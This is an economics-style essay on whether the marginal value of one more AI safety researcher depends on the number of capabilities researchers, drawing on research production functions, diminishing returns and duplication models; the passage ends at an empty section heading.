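# Does the value of an extra AI safety researcher depend on how many people work on AI capabilities?

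## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out how a system arrives at its outputs) and evaluation (testing what a system can and will do). AI capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety. Funders, career advisers, laboratories and regulators often express the gap as a headcount ratio, the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers, and treat a low ratio as a reason to want more safety researchers.

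A funder who can pay for one more safety researcher may hear that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers thirty to one. It is not obvious whether this should change the funder's decision. A large capabilities workforce may make the hire more valuable by creating more danger for the new researcher to reduce. It may also make the hire less valuable by bringing dangerous systems so soon that the researcher has too little time to find anything useful. Or its size may not matter, because the researcher would do the same work to the same effect whether 3,000 or 300,000 people are building more capable models.

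Suppose the world has 1,000 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers. These are round figures for illustration, though the first is close to a published estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical safety work.

### Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

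Researchers do not agree on what counts as safety work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation. They observe that people in the field often use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines safety as a property of a system. A system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or deployment. Anyone who makes a system more reliable makes it safer in this sense, whatever their job title, so the definition cannot be used to separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers.

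Even with an agreed definition, the same work can advance both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give examples of capabilities work that improves safety and safety work that improves capabilities. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from broad data before developers adapt it to particular uses, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Training a language model on its users' preferences can count as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so a model that satisfies them better tends to be more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure both effects and improve the "safety-capabilities ratio". This ratio compares how safe a system is with how capable it is, so a laboratory could improve it even while its ratio of safety to capabilities staff fell.

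Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap in *Safetywashing*. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capabilities score. Then they checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks followed their ranking on that score. For MT-Bench, a conversation test commonly used to measure alignment, the correlation was 78.7 percent, while the average correlation between one capabilities benchmark and another was 67.5 percent. These models are from 2024, and a correlation across models does not prove that every method of raising the MT-Bench score also raises general ability. Still, a team that reported a better score as progress in alignment might have been doing capabilities work.

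The ratio can therefore change with the definition of safety research, even when the work stays the same. If 500 of the 30,000 capabilities researchers count as safety researchers under a broader definition, the count becomes 1,500 against 29,500, and the ratio falls from thirty to one to about twenty to one. Nobody has changed jobs, and the funder's new researcher will achieve the same as before. A headcount also leaves out other inputs to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks two of them, how much of the company's AI research AI systems perform themselves and how the company allocates its computing power.

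### Marginal and average value

The funder's money adds one researcher to an existing field. The marginal value of a researcher is the change in the outcome from adding one more, while the average value is the field's total effect divided by the number of people in it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, a reference page from a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, explains how the two are related. Marginal impact is below the average when each contribution adds less than the one before, and above it when each adds more. The page uses the common example of water and diamonds. People need water to live, but most people in rich countries have so much that one more gallon is worth very little to them, while one more diamond is worth a good deal. Similarly, safety research as a whole may be enormously important even if adding one more researcher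 is not.

Suppose the 1,000 safety researchers lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and 500 of them would have lowered it by 9. The average researcher then lowers it by 0.01 of a percentage point, but the second 500 added only one point, or 0.002 each. If returns keep falling, the next researcher will add at most 0.002, so a funder who values the hire by dividing the field's total effect by its size will overstate that value at least fivefold.

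A 2022 forum post on the expected impact of a safety career made this mistake. It gave the alignment research community a 10 percent chance of averting disaster in scenarios where its work plausibly mattered, then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that a field of 500 would surely have much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The author agreed that this was a gap and added a correction factor, which assumes that each researcher's contribution declines exponentially as the field grows. The author set the rate of decline by asking what would happen if the field were half its size.

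The correction can be large. In the example above, where half the field achieves 90 percent of the effect, an exponential decline makes the next researcher worth between 5 and 6 percent of the average. The second 500 researchers are worth 20 percent of the average as a group, but each one's value keeps falling from the 501st to the 1,000th. The error is smaller with other curves. The commenter thought that the post's results might be only a bit smaller if each further doubling of effort removed 5 to 10 percent of the risk.

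### Diminishing returns

The answer therefore depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve. Returns diminish when each addition yields less than the one before while everything else stays fixed. In research this often happens because people pick the most promising problems first, and later arrivals work on what remains or repeat what others are doing. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that a researcher who joins a crowded problem should expect a lower marginal impact. This crowding comes from people working on the same problem. Thirty thousand people building more capable models do not use up the open questions in interpretability, although they may compete with safety teams for staff and computing power.

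Two formulas for diminishing returns come up constantly. One raises the number of researchers to an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 1.41 instead of 2. The other is the natural logarithm, written ln, which rises by the same amount, about 0.69, every time the number doubles. Going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 therefore adds only as much as going from 100 to 200 did, at ten times the cost in people. For a field of N researchers, one more adds

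ln(N + 1) − ln(N) ≈ 1/N

which for 1,000 researchers is about 0.001.

If benefits follow this curve, the headcount ratio is a poor guide to the value of another safety researcher. In a world with 10 safety researchers and 300 capabilities researchers, the ratio is still one to thirty, but an eleventh safety researcher adds about 0.095, nearly a hundred times as much as the 1,001st adds in the larger world. If the larger world's capabilities workforce doubles to 60,000 while its safety workforce stays at 1,000, the ratio halves, but the next safety researcher still adds 0.001. If the number of capabilities researchers affects the value of the hire, it must do so in a way that this formula leaves out.

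*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a university student's attempt to estimate the value of one early-career researcher, shows where such routes might lie. The method assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the risk, by default 5 percent. A new graduate with a few years to work adds about 1.7 researcher-years, after an adjustment for inexperience, to a field total of roughly 15,000. This is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which removes about 0.0008 percent of the risk. The student then multiplies this by 0.3 to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job anyway.

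The number of capabilities researchers is not an input to the calculation. It could matter only through other inputs: the probability of catastrophe, the share of risk that a doubling removes, and the date on which AI matches general human abilities, which is when the calculation ends the career. The author admits that nobody has measured the effect of a doubling. According to an update, the post also misreported a forecasting group's probability of catastrophe as 0.75 percent, when the group's figure was 25 percent. The post's dollar values are therefore of little use, but the structure of the calculation does not depend on them.

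Returns need not diminish everywhere. *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, disputes the common belief that an organization's fifth employee must achieve less than its fourth. It argues that organizations of just a few people often do much better as they grow. This can be true even if returns diminish in the field as a whole. A new interpretability group of four may gain more from its fifth member than from its fourth, even while the other 996 safety researchers hinder one another, so a funder would want to know which group the new researcher will join.

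Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a more basic doubt about reasoning at the margin. They argue that the usual methods of assessing charities rest on an empirical assumption about the size of the benefits, and that this assumption is false in many contexts. Thresholds are one source of difficulty. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and needs 1,200 to solve a safety problem. The next researcher adds nothing, and the 1,200th appears to add everything. A funder who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,001 to 2,000 can still estimate that the next researcher has a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. But a funder who knows that the threshold is far away should either pay for a large expansion or spend the money on something else, and couldn't learn this from an estimate of the value of one more researcher.

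### Three uses of the ratio

Much of the confusion about the headcount ratio comes from using it to answer three questions: how bad the situation is, what one more safety researcher is worth, and what policy should aim for.

The ratio is useful as a rough sign of how bad things are. Many people close to the work believe that safety is falling behind. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that researchers think the leading companies are too intent on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from 1,386 employees of those companies, warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A ratio of one to thirty is consistent with these worries, but nobody knows what ratio would be enough.

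A bad situation does not by itself make an extra researcher valuable. If a dangerous system will arrive in a month, a recruit who needs a year of training will do almost nothing to help. An extra researcher can also be very valuable when the risk is modest, if only a handful of people are studying it.

A regulator can do things that the funder cannot. Even if one more safety researcher is worth a great deal, requiring laboratories to keep a minimum ratio of safety to capabilities researchers may only lead them to relabel existing staff, and slowing capabilities work may reduce the risk by more than any number of new hires. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort rather than to require a ratio. The effort would build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that governments and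 companies could choose to give themselves more time.

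## Estimating what one more researcher adds to knowledge

A safety researcher usually affects the outcome by finding something out, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. The first step in valuing the hire is therefore to estimate how much one more researcher adds to what the field knows. Economists study this with a research production function, a formula that gives the rate of new knowledge from the number of researchers and the knowledge already held. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on the growth of whole economies:

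new knowledge per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall. The labor exponent, λ, is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much in a year. λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work. The knowledge exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, negative if they make new ones harder because the easy ones have already been made, and zero if these effects cancel out.

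Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives what one more researcher adds:

added knowledge per year = λ × θ × L^(λ−1) × A^φ

The average researcher produces θ × L^(λ−1) × A^φ, which is the same expression without the λ in front. The next researcher therefore adds λ times as much as the average one. If λ is 0.5, the next researcher adds half the average. This is the value from the earlier example, where doubling the staff raised output by 41 percent. Suppose the 1,000 safety researchers produce 1,000 units of knowledge a year. The average researcher produces one unit, and the 1,001st would add half a unit. If the field grew to 4,000 people, it would produce 2,000 units a year, and the next researcher would add a quarter of a unit.

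Like the logarithmic formula, this expression doesn't include capabilities researchers, because L and A both describe the safety field. The number of capabilities researchers can still matter in other ways. Capabilities work might give safety researchers better tools or better models to study. It might also change how much a unit of safety knowledge is worth, or how much time there is to use it.

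### Evidence that research productivity has fallen

Many models of economic growth, starting with Paul Romer's in 1990, assume that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided each technology's annual growth rate by the number of people trying to improve it, and called the result research productivity. If the assumption is right, research productivity stays constant.

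Companies report their research spending more often than their number of researchers. The economists therefore divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. As they explain in the 2017 working paper of the same title, this also allows for differences in talent. If a growing field has to hire less able people, they earn less and so add less to the count.

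Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, 35 percent a year, held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of adding up research spending across the industry give a factor between 8 and 26.

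Crop yields in the United States grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold and its productivity fell 52-fold. When Bloom and colleagues also counted research on protecting corn from pests and weeds, total research rose about fivefold and its productivity fell 12-fold. Cotton was an exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3 percent a year on this broader count.

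For medicine, the economists compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications on each disease. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But the productivity of cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so they concluded that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

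They found a similar fall for the US economy as a whole. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labor and capital yields. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so the country had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculation with two other measures of researchers' pay and puts the fall at between 4.1 and 4.4 percent a year, rather than about 5 percent.

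A rapid fall in research productivity does not mean that a field is nearly exhausted. The growth rates in the working paper imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips and below −2 for the whole economy. So existing knowledge helped chip researchers a great deal, but their productivity still fell faster than the economy's because the industry hired so quickly. If a safety field expanded at the same pace, its research productivity could also fall steeply while its prospects remained good.

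These results are less useful to a funder considering the next hire than they may seem. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, which means that the next researcher adds exactly as much as the average one. They did so because economists do not agree on a better value, the wage adjustment already covers differences in talent, and a lower λ would change the size of the fall but not its direction. Duplication may also matter less when a field grows gradually. But the funder wants to know how much the 1,001st researcher would add this year compared with the other 1,000, and Bloom and colleagues assumed this rather than measuring it. Their evidence is about how much harder research becomes over decades.

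### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

Some critics dispute the use of growth rates to measure research productivity. An essay in an OECD book gives the example of crop yields. Suppose a research team of constant size raises a yield of 100 bushels an acre by 1.5 bushels a year. By the time the yield reaches 150 bushels, the growth rate has fallen from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, so by this measure research productivity has fallen by a third. Yet the team still adds 1.5 bushels a year. In the formula, this is a φ of zero, meaning past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

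Others question the count of researchers. The blog Nintil points out that the fall in research productivity for Moore's law is 347-fold in the working paper if Intel is the only company included, against 18-fold for the industry. Intel may simply have become worse at research. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, added research equipment and other capital to the formula, using US data from 1968 to 2019. They found that researchers and capital are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. With capital included, the productivity of research labor rose by about 1 percent a year. A shortage of equipment, or of computing power in AI, can therefore be mistaken for ideas getting harder to find.

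The most direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from economic growth, whereas Fort and colleagues counted patents and studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to all US private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell among companies listed on the stock market but rose among firms as a whole. When they gave more weight to important patents, the number per dollar rose among listed companies too. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not explain declined.

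They also estimated how patenting changes when a firm changes its research budget, which comes closer to measuring λ. Early in the period, a 1 percent rise in a firm's research spending went with 0.26 percent more patents. By 2016 it went with 0.48 percent more, so a firm's last research dollar added roughly half as many patents as its average dollar. This is not quite the number the funder needs. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are not causal and that patents cover only some ideas. Also, a firm that wins a patent may have beaten a rival to the same invention, in which case the field gains less than the firm does.

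If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a lack of ideas is slowing growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that the policy remedy is to add researchers if each one simply finds less than before, but that this will not help if the obstacle lies elsewhere. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Safety research could face a similar obstacle. If a researcher finds a better way to test models for dangerous behavior but no laboratory adopts it, the field will have learned something without reducing the risk.

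### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI safety than corn is. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the formula for several kinds of software. They concentrated on the returns to research effort:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The ratio combines what researchers add now with the effect of their discoveries on later work. If a field keeps 1 percent more researchers for so long that what it knew at the start is negligible compared with what it has learned since, it ends up with r percent more knowledge than it otherwise would.

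Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured progress by how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the developers' testing platform. From 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39, φ at 0.52 and r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. They could not rule out an r of 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing would have given 2.4, almost three times their estimate. Their estimate may still be off, because developers may run more tests when progress looks likely, in which case testing partly follows progress instead of causing it.

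If safety research had the same exponents, the next researcher would add 39 percent as much as the average one in the first year. Because φ is positive, early discoveries would make later ones easier. If the researcher stayed until the field's knowledge had doubled, their total contribution would be about 46 percent of the average, and over a very long period it would approach 82 percent. So a funder who knew both exponents would also need to know how long the work could continue before it had to be used.

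For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation, the average speed of improvement over four to 21 years. They measured research effort by counting the authors who had published on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible values and used the observation to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns r, median (90% interval) | Labor exponent λ, median (90% interval) |
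|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) |
| Linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) |

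The intervals for λ are too wide to guide a hiring decision. In computer vision, the next researcher might add anywhere from 0.29 to 6 times as much as the average one.

More years of data would not necessarily help, because staff and knowledge tend to grow together. Suppose both grow by 10 percent a year. For growth to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of staff must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge, so here λ must equal 1 − φ. A λ of 0.4 with a φ of 0.6 then fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.9 with a φ of 0.1. The ratio of λ to 1 − φ, r, is 1 in both cases, but the next researcher adds 40 percent as much as the average researcher in the first case and 90 percent in the second. We can estimate r from such data, but we learn very little about λ, which the funder needs.

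This problem affects the figures for the whole US economy. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity in Bloom and colleagues' data, so 67 years of observations carried about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations would. They could not even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people believe this, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside these data. The two exponents were easier to separate in the chess data because testing and efficiency were less closely correlated.

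The chess estimate has since found its way into a larger model. The research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how AI automation could affect the world economy. For software research its default λ is 0.4 for labor, a figure loosely based on the chess result. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35, on the assumption that 1 percent more spending brings in only 0.35 percent more labor, and so arrives at an exponent of 0.14 for spending. The default r, with labor as the input, is 1.25, which implies a φ of 0.68. (The model's own φ is 0.32, because Epoch AI uses the symbol for what is here 1 − φ.)

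These defaults are not independent evidence that λ is about 0.4. Epoch AI describes the chess figure as a return to human labor, but Erdil and colleagues counted tests that computers ran. Still, 0.4 is more relevant than 0.14 to a grant that brings a new person into the field, because such a grant adds labor. If the money mainly raises the pay of people who already work there, 0.14 is more relevant.

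### What carries over to safety research

All these estimates come from outside safety research, and the closest ones, for computer vision and reinforcement learning, come from capabilities research. Estimating λ for safety would require measuring how much knowledge safety research produces, and the field has no agreed unit for that.

The value of φ can depend on the unit of measurement, as the chess data show. Players usually express strength as an Elo rating, and Erdil and colleagues treated every 143 rating points as a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Suppose a team of constant size adds 50 points a year. Its progress in rating points is constant, so φ is 0 on that scale, but efficiency grows at a steady rate of about 42 percent a year, so φ is 1 when progress is measured in efficiency. λ is the same on both scales, because a change of scale multiplies every researcher's contribution at a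 given moment by the same factor. So φ and r have no definite values for safety research until people agree on a scale. λ could have one without such agreement, but measuring it would still require some sign of whether the field discovers more when it has more people.

Many safety benchmark scores rise as models become more capable, so a higher score doesn't by itself show what safety researchers added. If a laboratory releases a larger model in the same year that it doubles its safety team, the score may rise even if the new researchers contributed nothing to it. Ren and colleagues want every new safety evaluation to report its correlation with capabilities, which would make this error easier to detect. A count of safety papers may be misleading because it can include work that isn't about safety. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat research as relevant to safety merely because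 a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, and that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants.

No one appears to have published a measurement of λ for safety research or surveyed experts to estimate it. The student's calculation assumes that each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of the risk, and more elaborate models also use assumed figures. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), safety progress grows with the computing power a company devotes to it, raised to an exponent that can differ between companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a scenario in which developers move all their computing power into safety research. They then have 20 times as much for safety as before but learn only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the original learning rate does not depend on computing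 power and the other half grows with its square root. The paper states that its numbers are not estimates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines what a regulator can commit to before it knows how safety research works.

For now, a funder has to use a value from other fields. The chess estimate and Fort and colleagues' later figure for patents both suggest that the next researcher adds 40 to 50 percent as much as the average one. The earlier example, in which half the safety field achieves 90 percent of its effect, was much more pessimistic, because it implies a λ of about 0.15 if the effect is proportional to the knowledge produced each year.

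### Whether a young field has higher returns

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that safety research is a young field, and the formula can support either one, depending on φ. Suppose two fields have the same staff, but one knows a quarter as much as the other. If φ is 0.5, the less advanced field makes discoveries half as fast because it has less to build on, but if φ is −0.5, it makes them twice as fast because more of the easy discoveries remain.

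The optimistic view is that the field has many good questions and few people to work on them. More people would try more approaches, which raises the chance that one of them is right. Cancer research became more productive for about a decade before it became less so, and safety research may still be in its own period of rising productivity. The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives two more reasons to favor growth: general concepts and tools help with any problem close to the field, and a field branches as it grows, giving newcomers more places to start. But the post also predicts diminishing returns from general work, and argues that a hard problem still needs people who work on it directly.

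Pessimists doubt that the field can make use of many more people yet. Some think that reliably aiming an advanced AI system at a chosen goal requires concepts that nobody has, and that finding them takes a long series of insights, each depending on the one before. If so, a thousand people could not do in one year what ten people would do in a hundred. New fields have also often taken decades to settle on shared methods, and until they do, researchers may keep starting again instead of building on each other's results. In the formula, λ is lower when work has to happen in sequence, and φ is lower when researchers cannot build on earlier results.

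Epoch AI describes a related limit in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. There may be a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once, and this limit may rise as technology improves. The usual models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that enough effort at any given time can produce progress at any speed. A safety field close to its limit would gain little from a thousand recruits this year, but might gain a good deal from them later, once it had better tools.

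These arguments probably apply to different kinds of safety research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and which people are fairly good at evaluating, from conceptual research, which they can often judge only by thinking about it. Many people can run experiments on current models in parallel and check each other's results. Conceptual work is harder to divide up, and more ideas add little if researchers cannot tell which ones are good. If, for illustration, λ were 0.8 for experimental work and 0.2 for conceptual work, the next experimenter would add 80 percent as much as the average experimenter, and the next theorist 20 percent as much as the average theorist. The theorist could still be the better hire if the average theorist achieves more than four times as much as the average experimenter.

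## Correcting for duplicated work

Suppose the funder's new researcher spends a year developing a test for whether a model hides its abilities, and the test works. If another team would have published much the same test two years later, the hire has only given the field the test two years early. That may matter a great deal if a dangerous system arrives in those two years. But if the other team publishes in the same month, the hire has added little beyond an independent check on the result. Economists call this kind of problem an externality, because the newcomer makes some discoveries that a colleague would otherwise have made.

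A labor exponent λ estimated for a whole field already includes the effect of duplication, so a funder who uses one should not subtract duplication again. Modeling duplication separately is still useful because it shows when duplication is severe and what would reduce it.

### Researchers who choose at random

Suppose N researchers each pick one of M equally good projects at random, without knowing what the others have picked, and everyone finishes what they start. One researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/M. All N miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is close to e^(−N/M) when M is large. The number of different projects that get done is therefore about

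M × (1 − e^(−N/M))

If 600 researchers (close to the published estimate for technical safety staff) choose among 1,000 projects (an illustrative number), they complete about 451 different projects, or 0.75 per researcher. The next researcher adds something only by picking a project that everyone else has missed, which has probability e^(−0.6), or 0.55. So the next researcher adds 73 percent as much as the average one.

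Publication records do not show this difference. If people who do the same project share the credit equally, the newcomer can expect 0.75 of a project's credit but adds only 0.55 of a project. The other 0.20 is credit that colleagues would otherwise have received. The gap widens as the field becomes more crowded. With 2,000 researchers and the same 1,000 projects, a newcomer can expect 0.43 of a project's credit but adds 0.14 of a project. The 30,000 capabilities researchers do not affect these figures unless they choose projects from the same list.

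Gabrovski's *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (2017) applies the same model to firms deciding what to invent. Without coordination, several firms can choose the same project while nobody tries another. In the calibrated version, 39 percent of innovations duplicate another firm's. In an earlier draft, *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth* (2017), firms leave about 34 percent of possible projects undone.

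### Too much research or too little

If duplication is common, an economy might be better off with less research. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, considered duplication, which they call "stepping on toes", alongside three other effects. One also encourages too much research, because a firm can profit by taking customers from an older product without adding much that is new. The other two encourage too little, because researchers "stand on the shoulders" of earlier ones without paying them, and inventors capture only part of the benefit their inventions bring to others.

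Jones and Williams fitted their model to US data. In a typical case, with a real interest rate of 7 percent, the best amount of research depends on λ as follows.

| Labor exponent λ | Best share of output for research, relative to the actual share |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 2.55 |

To find a plausible λ, they used cautious values, multiplying the return on research spending (30 percent) by that spending's share of output (2.2 percent) and dividing by the growth rate of productivity (1.25 percent). The result is about 0.5, which they treat as a lower bound. They conclude that the economy does too little research unless duplication is extremely strong and interest rates are very high. They doubt an earlier estimate of about 0.2 because it relies on patent counts.

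This verdict does not carry over directly to safety research. In the model, if firms took account only of duplication, they would cut research by half when λ is 0.5. If they took account only of the help they give to later researchers, they would raise it by 16 to 36 percent. The verdict depends on the benefit that inventors fail to capture, which would raise research by 140 percent if they could capture it. A charitable funder is not trying to capture profits, so the 1.67 in the table does not show how large the safety field should be. The calculation does show that a field can waste half of each addition and still be too small. Gabrovski's calibration instead supports a tax on research, so economists have not settled the question even for ordinary inventions.

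### Races in structural biology

Duplication is hard to observe in most fields because a team that learns it has lost a race often drops the project without leaving a record. Structural biologists, who work out the 3D shapes of proteins and other large molecules, leave a better record. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for separate teams that had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017, involving 5 percent of 67,297 projects. The true rate must be higher, since this method misses teams that gave up before depositing anything.

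Scientists overestimate the danger of being scooped at this late stage. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists, who on average estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted their own paper. The actual rate in the data was 3 percent. The scientists also expected the losing paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but it got only 21 percent fewer. A funder who hears safety researchers complain that everyone is working on the same thing should therefore ask for examples.

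In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts that scientists knew before they started. Structures predicted to attract the most citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of government-funded teams, whose task was to cover many kinds of structure and who cared less about publishing first. By that comparison, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

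The random-choice model is too optimistic because it assumes that people spread out evenly. Suppose 300 of the 600 safety researchers pick from 100 fashionable projects and the other 300 pick from the remaining 900. They then complete about 350 different projects instead of 451. On average, a newcomer who picks a fashionable project adds 0.05 of a project, and one who picks any other adds 0.72. A fashionable project would have to be worth more than 14 times as much as an unfashionable one to make up for the crowding. The funder would learn more by asking what the new researcher plans to work on than by looking at the size of the field.

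Safety research may be less prone to such races than structural biology. Hill and Stein point out that researchers crowd onto the same projects only if they agree on which ones are promising, which is less likely in a field whose unsolved problems aren't clearly laid out. In their survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, structural biologists expected the largest increase in competition for more promising projects. Experimental safety work, in which many teams test the same few models, probably resembles structural biology more than conceptual safety work does.

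### When repetition is useful

The model assigns no value to completing the same project a second time, but a repeat can show whether the first result was right. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI model will help with a dangerous task, and initially considers yes and no equally likely. If one team's tests give the right answer 70 percent of the time, the laboratory can be 70 percent confident in that team's result. If a second team with independent tests of the same accuracy agrees, the laboratory's confidence should rise to 84 percent. When the laboratory is deciding whether to release the AI model, that added confidence may be worth more than a first result on a minor question.

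Later versions of rushed protein structures recovered about 75 percent of the quality lost to racing. But between 13 and 40 percent of the X-ray structures in the database are repeats, depending on the definition, and Hill and Stein estimate that improving on rushed work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An improved structure usually requires a new experiment. If one team rushes a structure in six months and another spends a year redoing it properly, the field has spent eighteen months on work that a careful first team could have done in twelve.

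The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds, which is far from true of hard problems. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 percent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 10 percent with one team, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. An eleventh team would add 3.5 percentage points. If p is 1 percent, ten teams have a 9.6 percent chance, and an eleventh would add 0.9 points, almost as much as the 1 point the first team added.

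This makes the correction for duplication much smaller. If the 600 researchers who choose evenly among 1,000 projects each have only a 10 percent chance of success, about 58 projects succeed, and the next researcher adds 97 percent as much as the average one, compared with 73 percent when every attempt succeeds. Two researchers may well work on the same project, but the first will probably fail, so the second is seldom redundant.

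The attempts have to be independent. If all ten teams used the same method, and there was a 50 percent chance that it could not work and otherwise a 20 percent chance of success for each team, each team alone would still have a 10 percent chance. Together they would have a 45 percent chance, instead of the 65 percent they would have if their attempts were independent, and adding more teams could never raise it above 50 percent. An eleventh researcher with a different method would be worth much more than one who used the same method.

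Software contests provide some evidence that parallel attempts help mainly on uncertain problems. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 contests on 645 problems, where the same problem often went to groups of different sizes. Contestants generally did worse with more rivals, apparently because they tried less hard when they were less likely to win. But a larger group was also more likely to contain one exceptional solution. On problems that combined several areas of knowledge, where nobody could be sure of the best approach, this second effect was stronger and larger groups produced better winning solutions.

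### How organization changes the correction

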